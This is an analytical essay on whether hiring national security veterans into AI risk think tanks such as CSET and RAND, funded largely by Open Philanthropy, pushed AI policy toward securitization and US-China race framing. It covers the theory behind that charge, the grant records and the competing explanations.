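# National security veterans in AI governance: the securitization criticism and what was gained

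## What the criticism says and what securitization means

AI risk policy is the research, advocacy and government work that aims to prevent severe harms from advanced artificial intelligence, whether from misuse, accidents or systems that people can no longer control. In the United States, its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Think tanks use the money to produce research that officials read. Two that come up often are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and RAND, a research organization that has advised the American military since the 1940s. Fellowship programs such as the Horizon Fellowship place people in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Governments run commissions and testing institutes, and the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI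 and Anthropic, employ policy staff.

Since about 2019 organizations of all these kinds have brought in national security veterans: people whose earlier careers were in defense, intelligence or security policy, in or out of uniform. The sums behind the think tanks are large. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $100 million, according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. The companies have followed. In the summer of 2026 a podcast page, Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, introduced Sasha Baker of OpenAI and Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic as their companies' heads of national security policy. Chhabra had earlier passed through CSET and the Biden White House, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, which the article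 discloses.)

Defenders of this recruitment say it brought influence on policy, access to government and skills the field lacked, while critics say it changed the field's goals.

### The charge, link by link

In its strongest form, the criticism is that the field began with a worry about a technology that might endanger everyone, whoever built it, and then hired people whose training concerns rival states. Such people do their jobs well when they ask who the adversary is, what he can do, how to stay ahead of him and what to keep from him. Advocates also noticed that officials listened harder when China came up. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it is an open secret that attaching the word "China" to a proposal is a way to get it done in Washington. So, the critics say, the field grew used to secrecy and took up race framing, which describes AI development as a contest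 between states in which finishing first is the main goal. Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project began to look like sensible policy. Such a project would be a secret, government-led program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) before anyone else. If Washington acts on the race framing, Beijing has reason to race as well, and the field has helped to produce the danger it set out to reduce.

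Securitization can do this damage without anyone acting in bad faith, and the damage would be hard to repair even if the people involved changed their minds. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the process is irreversible once information has become privileged, companies have built their position on defense contracts, and the Pentagon has a budget line to protect.

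Published versions of the criticism differ. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accuses think tanks with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, of using their access to the Biden White House to push a hawkish agenda. Its main evidence is the semiconductor export bans of October 2022, which came after senior officials with CSET connections had written in favor of using export rules to hold back Chinese AI. That criticism concerns the field's influence on government, while the complaint about veterans concerns the security world's influence on the field. Both could be true, but they require different evidence, and some careers fit either. Jason Matheny researched existential risk (risk to the survival of humanity) at Oxford and later worked at CSET and on the National Security Commission on AI, so he could be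 described as a safety researcher who went into security or as a security official who shaped safety. AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* offers another version, which counts talk of existential risk itself among the causes, as an excuse for fielding military AI too fast.

The complaint about veterans breaks into four causal links:

1. Recruitment: AI risk organizations hire national security veterans.
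2. Language: the veterans, or the officials whom the field now wants to persuade, change how the field talks about AI.
3. Habits and proposals: the new language changes what the field keeps secret, which risks it studies and what it asks governments to do.
4. Policy: governments act differently because of those proposals.

The recruitment is easy to document, but documenting it doesn't establish the rest of the argument. If a reader gives each of the four links a 70 percent chance of holding, provided that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴). A critic does not always need the whole chain, though. If the field's research narrowed because of its new language, that is a harm even if Washington would have adopted the same policies anyway. Policy can also turn hawkish without the field contributing to the change.

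The language link covers two different mechanisms. A former intelligence officer may bring old habits of speech to a new job, or a lifelong safety researcher may learn to talk about China because it helps them get meetings. Leicht suspects the second is common, because Republicans have little appetite for regulating a commercial product and perhaps more for making a strategic asset reliable. This gives safety advocates a motive to describe AI as a strategic asset, and they would still have that motive if every veteran left the field.

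### What securitization theory claims

Critics often use one word, "securitization", for the language, proposals and policy links together. Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. The term comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars, and its standard treatment is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde.

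Wæver had proposed the root idea in a 1995 chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*. It treats "security" as a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise or a bet does. By calling a development a security issue, a representative of the state claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. The 1998 book divides this process into parts. A securitizing actor claims that something threatens a referent object, which is the thing to be protected. If an audience accepts the claim, measures become possible that ordinary politics would not have allowed.

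A hypothetical example about AI contains all of these elements. A senator tells Congress, "If China builds superintelligence first, the United States will not survive as a free country, so the government must take control of the leading AI laboratories." (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human.) The senator is the securitizing actor, China with superintelligence is the threat, the United States is the referent object, Congress is the audience, and the takeover of private companies is the exceptional measure. If Congress does not accept the senator's claim, the senator has made what the theory calls a securitizing move, but the issue has not yet been securitized.

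The theory does not cover whether the senator is right. Even an asteroid on course for Earth would become a security issue only after someone with standing called it one and others agreed. This matters for the argument over veterans because each side tends to treat the word "securitization" as evidence. People may have securitized AI without exaggerating the danger, but showing that the danger is real does not answer the criticism, which concerns what the security label brings with it.

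According to Wæver, the word "security" is historically tied to military defense, so using it suggests threat and response and gives the state the leading role. He doubted that this always helps, and gave environmental damage as an example. He also warned that those in power can use the label to gain control of an issue for their own purposes. He borrowed from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, the point that entering a war is a political decision, but whoever enters must then follow the logic of war, in which the only outcomes are victory and defeat. Wæver thought this logic could spread by metaphor to other fields, and a "race" for AI looks like an example.

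The weakest part of the theory is its account of the audience. The 1998 book says that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such", but it offers little guidance on who the audience is or how an observer would recognize acceptance. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, covers these complaints and some proposed fixes. Mark Salter separates popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with its own expectations. Paul Roe separates moral support from a formal mandate, using the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 as his case. Tony Blair failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament and went to war. For AI, the audience whose consent counts could also be small, perhaps a few officials who write export rules or a congressional committee. A poll showing that voters care little about an AI race would therefore not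 settle whether anyone had securitized AI.

Another proposed repair, from a study of trafficking in Central Asia, treats a change in policy as the sign that securitization has occurred. That is practical, but if a hawkish policy proves that securitization happened, securitization cannot also explain the policy. The critic needs evidence of acceptance that is separate from the policy, such as who cited whom, who drafted what, or which arguments officials gave in private before they acted.

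Scholars also disagree about how exceptional the measures have to be. The Copenhagen School had emergencies in mind. Others, including Thierry Balzacq, don't draw a sharp line between normal and exceptional politics, and also study routine practices, tools and images. If a foundation starts asking grant applicants about China, that may be the beginning of securitization by the looser standard, but it isn't securitization by the older one.

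### Whose survival

In the senator's sentence, the referent object, or the thing to be protected, is a nation. If it is humanity instead, most of the rest changes too, as in "Superintelligence could kill everyone, so the United States and China must both stop building it." Here the threat is the technology, both governments have to be persuaded, and the exceptional measure is a joint halt. Securitization meant to protect humanity as a whole is called macrosecuritization.

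Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, centered his work on the contrast between treating a danger as a threat to humanity and treating it as a threat to the nation. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the abstract of his dissertation on why states fail to act against threats to the whole species. He compared the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and artificial intelligence from 2014 on. He concluded that the great powers decide the outcome. They can reach agreement if the humanity view prevails among them, but if national securitization prevails, they fear their rivals more than the shared threat and each looks after its own strength.

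Under Sears's distinction, a person can believe that AI threatens human survival and want extraordinary measures against it, yet reject every proposal that treats the matter as America's survival against China's. The criticism of the veterans therefore does not depend on doubt about AI risk, and some of the people with the most reason to make it are those who take the risk most seriously.

His explanation also leaves much room for causes other than recruitment, because which account wins depends on three variables: how stable the distribution of power among states is, how much power domestic securitizing actors have over their audiences and where those actors' interests lie, and what political leaders already believe about threats. Veterans in AI policy could plausibly affect the domestic actors, and perhaps occasionally a leader's beliefs, but they did not cause the rise of China. The atomic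 case also shows that an expert community can choose the humanity account and still lose. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, its author's summary of a paper in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears, describes how leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely recognized, states had built arrangements around the bomb that were hard to undo. This history also gives the critics a reason for urgency, since the choice of account may matter only in the early years.

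In 1995 Wæver thought that "global security" had no clear meaning, because the only working tradition of security was that of the state. If he was right, making humanity the referent object may lead toward national security even if no veteran pushes for it, since national governments have the means to act. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023), a response to Sears, raises a related worry in its subtitle, that a policy meant to safeguard humanity might globalize power instead. *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025), an article on nuclear weapons, treats national security and the protection of humanity as distinct but often intertwined, because a state that ignores the survival of civilization undermines its own. An official who cares only about the United States therefore has a reason to fear uncontrolled AI, and a good part of the case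 for hiring veterans rests on that overlap.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, classes narratives of existential and systemic risk as securitizing moves in their own right. By that standard, the field was already securitizing AI when it warned of extinction, before national security veterans joined it. At most, recruiting them changed the referent object from everyone to one country, and the critics have to show that it did.

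### Securitization as a matter of degree

The speech-act theory is awkward to use for tracking actual institutions. Leicht offers a plainer working definition, under which AI becomes more securitized whenever AI capabilities, or decisions about their development, spread and use, move from civilian and commercial circles into the national security apparatus. He treats this as a spectrum, with the Manhattan Project and aircraft carrier construction at the most securitized end. Energy production is somewhat securitized. Microelectronics, computers and the internet are near the other end, mostly in private hands despite their enormous strategic value.

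The two definitions can classify the same event differently. A procurement contract moves AI along Leicht's spectrum even if nobody has made a speech about survival, and such a speech has no effect on AI's position there if the companies still make every decision. In March 2025 Leicht placed the United States well toward the civilian end. Defense contracts for AI were a tiny part of the military budget, and when President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. Leicht's larger worry was that confident predictions of securitization would help bring it about.

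One technology can also occupy several points on the spectrum at once, because decisions about who develops AI and who may buy it need not move together. Under export controls, for example, the laboratories stay private while the list of permitted customers becomes a security matter. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) describes these controls, along with investment and visa restrictions, as strategic logic that the state imposes on commercial fields from above. A critic who says that AI "has been securitized" should specify which decisions have moved along the spectrum, and how far.

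### Three explanations for the same change

Suppose the language of AI policy did shift toward national security. The recruits are one possible cause, and there are two serious rivals.

AI companies have their own interest in presenting AI as a national security matter. In 2017, before the recruitment of national security veterans, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI Manhattan Project and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Transformer, which retells this from the *New Yorker*, also cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 warning to the Senate that restrictions on areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what companies submitted to the government's consultation on its AI Action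 Plan and finds the security framing throughout; once leadership in AI is treated as a matter of national survival, the case against regulation becomes hard to resist. Leicht adds that a close relationship with the security services would protect today's leading developers from newcomers.

The other rival explanation is the growth of AI capabilities. Governments may talk about AI as a security matter because it has become one. Transformer reports that key members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and even Leicht, who opposes rapid securitization, grants that government intervention becomes nearly necessary at some level of capability. Stanford FSI introduced the 2026 conversation between Baker and Chhabra with a list of AI news from the preceding weeks, which included a breach of the servers of Hugging Face, a company that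 hosts AI models, and the arrival of new models such as Kimi K3. Such events can put AI on a security agenda without a think tank's involvement.

These causes can feed one another. Rising capabilities give a foundation a reason to hire veterans, so hiring and hawkish language could rise together even if the veterans changed nobody's mind. Companies hire veterans too, and what those veterans say can reflect both company interest and professional habit. Timing helps separate the causes, but it doesn't consistently favor one explanation. The remarks of 2017 and 2018 came too early for the recruits to have caused them. The chip controls of October 2022 came a month before ChatGPT, so the alarm that followed its release can't explain them, though worries about earlier models could. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* describes the impulse to securitize AI as global, with institutions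 in each place turning it into different practices. American hiring cannot easily account for the global impulse, although it might account for some of its American form. The most useful evidence would come from organizations that hired veterans but kept their old language, or that changed their language without hiring any.

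## Who was recruited into AI policy institutes, and why

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was founded with AI risk money, and people from defense and intelligence took most of its senior posts. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to Georgetown to launch the center. CSET focused on security from the day it opened. Georgetown called it the largest American center on AI and policy, and announced that it would study the "national security implications of emerging technologies".

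### A think tank for security officials

CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, came from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American intelligence agencies. He ran it from 2015 to 2018, according to *How to Predict the Future*, a Statecraft interview with him. Before working in intelligence, he worked for years in global health, co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on meat grown from cells, and spent time at Oxford, Princeton and a Johns Hopkins laboratory. When CSET opened, he also served on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018.

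Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning on a public grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It believed that Matheny was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. It had also consulted leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking, whom it did not name, and concluded that they respected him. It thought nobody else combined these qualities to the same degree.

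Besides Matheny, the page describes seven members of the founding team, and four of them were plainly national security veterans:

- Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had been co-director of an office at IARPA and deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security.
- William Hannas, the lead analyst, had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which works from published material.
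- Michael Sulmeyer had directed plans for cyber policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and before that had worked at the Pentagon on arms control and on strategic stability with Russia and China.
- James Baker had served at the State Department and the National Security Council, then sat for 15 years on the appeals court for the armed forces.

Of the remaining three, Ben Buchanan was a Georgetown scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft. Tessa Baker, who ran operations, had consulted for the Joint Staff and several civilian agencies. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy itself, then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI.

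Five of the eight were national security veterans, which is a high share but little evidence of what they thought. Open Philanthropy expected "safety-conscious advice" from the team as a whole. However, it credited only Matheny individually with unusual attention to technological risk, and none of the other biographies mentions work on AI accidents or loss of control. This is weak evidence because short biographies leave a lot out, but it suggests that the foundation relied on Matheny for the safety-conscious outlook and on the rest mostly for their competence and standing.

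A foundation worried about AI wanted a security think tank partly for reasons that would have supported almost any policy institute. If AI kept advancing, people would ask governments to act, through funding or regulation, and the details of that action could matter a great deal. Nobody could foresee those details in 2019, so it made sense to ensure that officials would have good advice when they needed it.

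The rest of Open Philanthropy's reasoning was specific to security officials, who it thought often cared too much about technological superiority. It believed some of the most important AI risks came from accidents and from the unplanned effects of many systems acting together, including arms-race dynamics and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a side attacks because it fears its weapon will soon be useless. A single-minded pursuit of superiority could make all of these risks much worse, so officials who took them seriously might reduce the danger more than almost anyone else.

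The funder started with much the same worry that critics now raise against it. It saw the security establishment's habit of racing as dangerous and CSET as part of the solution.

### Danzig's argument about superiority

Open Philanthropy took its view of superiority from Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. He set it out in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Danzig was writing for his former colleagues, and he starts by granting that the American military has good reasons to seek superiority over every potential adversary, but he argues that superiority is not the same as security.

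Superiority is meant to protect a country through deterrence, because an enemy who expects to lose will not attack. Deterrence works only on someone deciding whether to attack, so it does nothing about a software fault or a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory. Danzig expects complex, opaque, new and interactive technologies to produce accidents, sabotage and what he calls emergent effects, which appear in a whole system although no single part contains them.

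New technology almost always spreads soon after its invention, and the rival states that acquire it may have lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets than the United States. As more countries acquire dangerous systems, those systems also interact in more ways. Officials should therefore expect progress toward superiority to raise the risk of losing control. Danzig adds that nobody can estimate this risk reliably, and that he sees no way to eliminate it or even stop it from growing.

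His main example of an emergent effect is the outbreak of the First World War, which he discussed in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018). Railroads, telegraphs and mass mobilization had never operated together on such a scale, and each power felt pressure to move before the others were ready. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia but not France, his generals said no, because changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. Every part of the system worked more or less as designed, but the people nominally in charge could not control the whole.

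Officials usually answer such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop", a person who has the final say over the use of force. Danzig thinks this offers little protection, and less as time goes on, because a commander who learns about the battle only from computers can't act as an independent check on them. Breaking Defense illustrated the point with the Patriot missile system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The computer misidentified a British jet as hostile, the operator did not override it in time, and both crewmen died. The Army then ordered Patriot batteries out of automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and an American pilot died.

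Danzig proposes that the military plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and that it design systems from the start to fail safely. Adding control after everyone depends on a technology is very expensive and perhaps impossible. He also wants the United States to help its opponents avoid accidents, through shared reporting systems, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties, because a pathogen or an AI system that China releases by mistake could harm Americans as much as one released by the United States.

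Matheny already took a similar approach at IARPA. Danzig reprinted a list of questions that Matheny used there before the agency began a research program. How quickly could a major rival turn this technology into a weapon after learning of it? If someone stole it, would we regret having built it? How might foreign intelligence misread the program? Could defenses be developed before the offensive capability, or alongside it? In the later interview with Statecraft, Matheny put the chance that someone steals a given highly classified technology at 10 percent or more. At 10 percent, an agency with ten such programs has about a 65 percent chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the thefts are independent.

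The argument is good, but it weakens the case for race framing less than it first seems to. Danzig still calls superiority "our primary goal", and a reader could accept everything he writes about accidents and still want the United States to finish first, with better safety engineering. His point about the lower standards of other states could also support the opposite policy, since if rivals are careless, perhaps America should keep the technology from them. Danzig would reply that denial doesn't last because technology spreads, but the strength of that reply depends on how long a lead in AI can last. Some people expect the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. They think a short lead might be enough, and Danzig's history of bombs, satellites and stealth aircraft provides only an analogy against their view.

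Open Philanthropy also supported the report that it cited. In August 2017 it recommended $260,000 for Danzig to revise and publish a manuscript he had already drafted, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Technological Risks and National Security* says that the funder broadly agreed with him and thought his background made him a good person to spread the message among security officials. Helen Toner investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. A $400,352 renewal followed in September 2018 to take the same ideas to more American officials and to security leaders abroad, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*.

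*Technology Roulette* is better evidence of how the recruitment worked than of the foundation's view, because its support for that view is not quite independent. Danzig had drafted his manuscript before the money came, so the foundation had looked for an insider who already shared its view and paid for him to spread it. Some of his peers were at least willing to discuss it. When CNAS launched the report in June 2018, the speakers included a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an IARPA program manager and an office director from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

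### The risks on the grant page

Open Philanthropy listed four risks of the CSET grant. AI was still so poorly understood that useful advice might be impossible. CSET might draw attention to the intersection of security and AI and so prompt regulation too early, which could do harm. Matheny might leave, in which case the foundation "would need to reconsider" its support. CSET might also face unforeseen problems, as new organizations do.

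The foundation's worries did not include a militarized framing of AI. Its worry about premature regulation comes closest, because the foundation recognized that the security label attracts government attention. But it feared that officials would restrain AI too soon, while critics of securitization fear that officials will want to speed it up or take it over.

Open Philanthropy planned for people worried about AI to influence officials who were not worried enough. It did not discuss the possibility that the think tank would gradually adopt its readers' priorities, or that officials would pick out the findings about China and skip the ones about accidents. The omission is odd, given how clearly the same page describes the security world's attachment to superiority.

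It is unclear how much this shows, because CSET staff reviewed the page before publication, and a foundation may not want to print its worry that a new partner will adopt the outlook of the institutions it works with. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* also describes a grant of $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on ways to prevent miscalculation between states. This was a real effort to reduce the danger, though the CSET grant was more than 500 times as large.

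One of the listed risks came about when Matheny left CSET and went on to lead White House policy on technology and national security. By the time CSET announced a large new grant in 2021, Murdick was its director. The foundation may have reconsidered its support, but in August 2021 it granted CSET another $38.92 million over three years. With the founding grant and $8 million from that January, its grants to CSET totaled $101.92 million. CSET put the August increase at $42 million and its total funds for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million, with smaller contributions from other donors. It had grown to over 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports.

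Murdick said the money let researchers choose important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. CSET therefore mostly could not blame its clients for a narrow view, as a think tank funded by Pentagon contracts could. If its work leaned toward competition with China, the explanation has to be its mandate, its staff, or what its readers in government wanted.

### From Georgetown to RAND

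Matheny became president of RAND in July 2022 (RAND, 2022), and Open Philanthropy then funded his work there. Its first gift to RAND under Matheny, in April 2023, was $5.5 million to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy said that his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House had impressed it. He used the money to start a technology policy training program and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies among the uses of a larger gift made in October 2023.

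Some of the later gifts are listed on Open Philanthropy's pages and others on those of Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of its grantmaking. Two of the dates below come from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Open Philanthropy says only that a further $6 million came after support given in July 2024.

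| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | CNAS | $260,000 | Danzig's manuscript, workshop and speeches |
| September 2018 | CNAS | $400,352 | Further outreach by Danzig |
| January 2019 | Georgetown University | $55 million | Launch of CSET |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.92 million | General support |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Training program and research fund |
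| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | The same, plus the graduate school and a China center |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Training program and research fund |
| 2024, probably July | RAND | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Training program, research fund, graduate school and China center |

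The six gifts to RAND total $32 million, all to be spent at Matheny's discretion. That much trust in one person fits the earlier warning that support for CSET might not survive his departure, and it makes his priorities unusually important. In RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile from his first summer there, the short list begins with making democracies more competitive in the 21st century, followed by preventing technological disaster and then by the decline of respect for facts in American politics. Matheny evidently saw no contradiction between the first item, which critics can cite, and the second, which defenders can cite.

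Recruitment also worked differently at RAND than at CSET. Open Philanthropy created CSET and helped choose who would lead it, but RAND was advising the military long before these gifts arrived. RAND's *How We Are Funded* counts more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors. Government agencies are prominent among them, including all three military departments, the National Security Agency and several combatant commands in the 2025 fiscal year. People concerned with AI risk went to an institution already full of national security veterans, rather than bringing veterans in to work on AI risk, so the $32 million can't explain why RAND talks about security.

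What the gifts may have done is free some researchers from government clients. RAND says that it uses philanthropy for questions too big or too new for those clients, and that donors support much of the research at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. (RAND's part in the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, and the fellows it placed in government, are a separate matter.)

In 2026, both institutes still had leaders with this background. Matheny was still RAND's president that spring, and in March he named Matan Chorev to run its Global and Emerging Risks division. The division houses the AI center, a Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence and the China Research Center (RAND, *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026). In April, RAND (2026) announced three new trustees, including the nuclear security expert Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and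 Victoria Coleman, whom it called a leader in national security and technology.

Toner took over from Murdick at CSET as interim executive director in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). This put a researcher who had come from the funder in charge of the center the former IARPA director had founded. She still held the interim title when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. She described CSET as a team of 50, about the same size as in 2021.

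The two institutes' publications don't clearly support either side. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), written for CSET, examines how much harm machine learning failures could cause, the subject the foundation had hoped officials would hear about. In September 2026, however, CSET was advertising for a *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* to direct research on how the American government, its allies and its competitors can use AI effectively. At RAND, the China center that the gifts helped to fund could suggest a drift toward rivalry. Yet RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) argues that Washington and Beijing will have to work together on the risks of AGI, and starts from their 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Because individual reports can be picked to support either side, a fair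 test would sort all of the output by subject and year and check whether the share about accidents shrank as the staff grew.

### Why the criticism fits some recruits better than others

Danzig and, with some qualification, Matheny were national security veterans who already worried about dangerous technology when the AI risk field began to fund them. Danzig wanted treaties with opponents, and Matheny asked his program managers how a rival might misread their work, so the simplest version of the criticism, that a security career teaches people to think only about winning, fits neither of them. But Open Philanthropy picked them because they agreed with it, so their caution is poor evidence of how cautious an ordinary former official would be, and an institute with fifty employees can't fill every post with people like them. A better criticism is that respected, cautious founders lend their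 credibility to an institution and then leave. Another, which applies even while they stay, is that both accept American advantage as a proper goal, which someone who puts humanity first might not.

The securitization criticism fits conventional security professionals best. Hannas had spent years following Chinese science for the CIA, and Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon. Nothing on the grant page suggests that either joined CSET out of concern about AI accidents. If habits from earlier jobs shape how people write about AI, the effect should show in this group's work. But security professionals do varied work. Sulmeyer had earlier worked on arms control, which tries to keep competition from ending in war, and an analyst who reads Chinese can correct exaggerated claims about Beijing's progress as well as spread them.

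A critic also cannot show that the veterans changed the language at CSET by comparing it with how people talked before they came, because CSET did not exist then. If there was a change, it happened earlier, when a foundation worried about AI chose to put over $100 million into a security think tank rather than, for instance, one on consumer safety or labor. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, was on the foundation's staff, and the foundation made the choice for its own reasons. The funder is therefore more responsible for the security focus than the former officials who accepted the jobs.

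Toner took the opposite path from Hannas, starting in AI policy and strategy at Open Philanthropy before moving to a security think tank and earning a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown. People like her are not national security veterans when they arrive, so any later change in their work can't be a habit carried over from the Pentagon. It might come from colleagues, from learning which arguments officials listen to (the motive Leicht describes), or from learning more about the subject. A before-and-after comparison is easy to imagine only for this group, because its members wrote about AI before they moved into the security world. Matheny partly belongs here too, because he did research at Oxford before he went to IARPA. If researchers like these shifted the most, hiring fewer former officials would do little to prevent such shifts.

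## Race framing and how people come to adopt it

Defense contractors and technology executives were calling AI a contest with China before CSET opened in January 2019, so the veterans whom the AI risk field later hired did not introduce race framing to Washington. But they could still have brought it into the AI risk field or made it respectable there, and the critics' argument requires only that.

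The field had also described an AI race earlier. In *Racing to the Precipice*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a center for research on existential risk, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled an "AI arms race" between unnamed teams rather than countries. They treated the race as a danger and looked for ways to reduce it. The idea that the right response to a race is to win it came later.

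### Where the China story came from

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defense circles noticed at once, according to *Transformer*. Booz Allen, a consultancy and defense contractor, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that ranked the AI contest equal to or above the space race. Security professionals therefore helped start the race framing, but from outside the AI risk field.

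Sam Altman's reported pitch that same year about a Chinese AGI Manhattan Project does not fit the securitization criticism well. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, relays the *New Yorker*'s report that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. If that secondhand account is right, the race story came from an AI executive, and intelligence professionals doubted it.

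Companies soon began using the race story to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg's warning to the Senate in 2018 came after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, when he had good reason to expect new rules. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests that included faster data center construction and looser copyright rules.

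Defense companies wanted more military spending. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022. Defense companies benefited from this spending, though the Pentagon might have spent the money even without the argument about China.

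Transformer's history of the race framing draws on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, forthcoming when the article appeared in 2026. The paper describes technology companies as brokers that carried the China story to government and attached their own requests, including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Hashim edits Transformer, and Liu wrote the article. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu still names CSET and RAND, which Coefficient Giving has also funded, among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. But an account that puts most of the blame on companies is convenient for a foundation that funds think tanks.

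*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature and concluded that state actors and policy pundits largely drive the framing, because they see technology with both civilian and military uses as vital to national security. If so, companies amplified a story that officials already found natural. The events of 2017 don't show who led, because a government plan, a contractor's article and a company's pitch came so close together. It is easier to explain why companies kept using the framing. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, merging economic and security goals under the banner of an arms race wins American AI firms the patronage of their own government, and potentially of others.

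People who agree that there is a race can also still disagree on most policy questions. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes an event where three speakers all took the race for granted. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted to stop selling advanced chips to China. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted American technology to spread around the world. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to put beating China ahead of regulating AI. The Trump administration has used the race to justify more energy production and less regulation, as the host of Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* observed, while Amodei used it to argue for restricting trade. A safety organization can therefore adopt race framing and still support regulation, so critics have to look at what it proposes.

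### When the AI risk field changed

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, provides better timing evidence for the critics. According to the article, people who had worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general came to worry about China in particular, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first. That shift came after CSET opened and after the National Security Commission on AI warned in 2021 that China's progress should concern all Americans. But it also came after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so the timing fits the growth of AI capabilities about as well as it fits recruitment.

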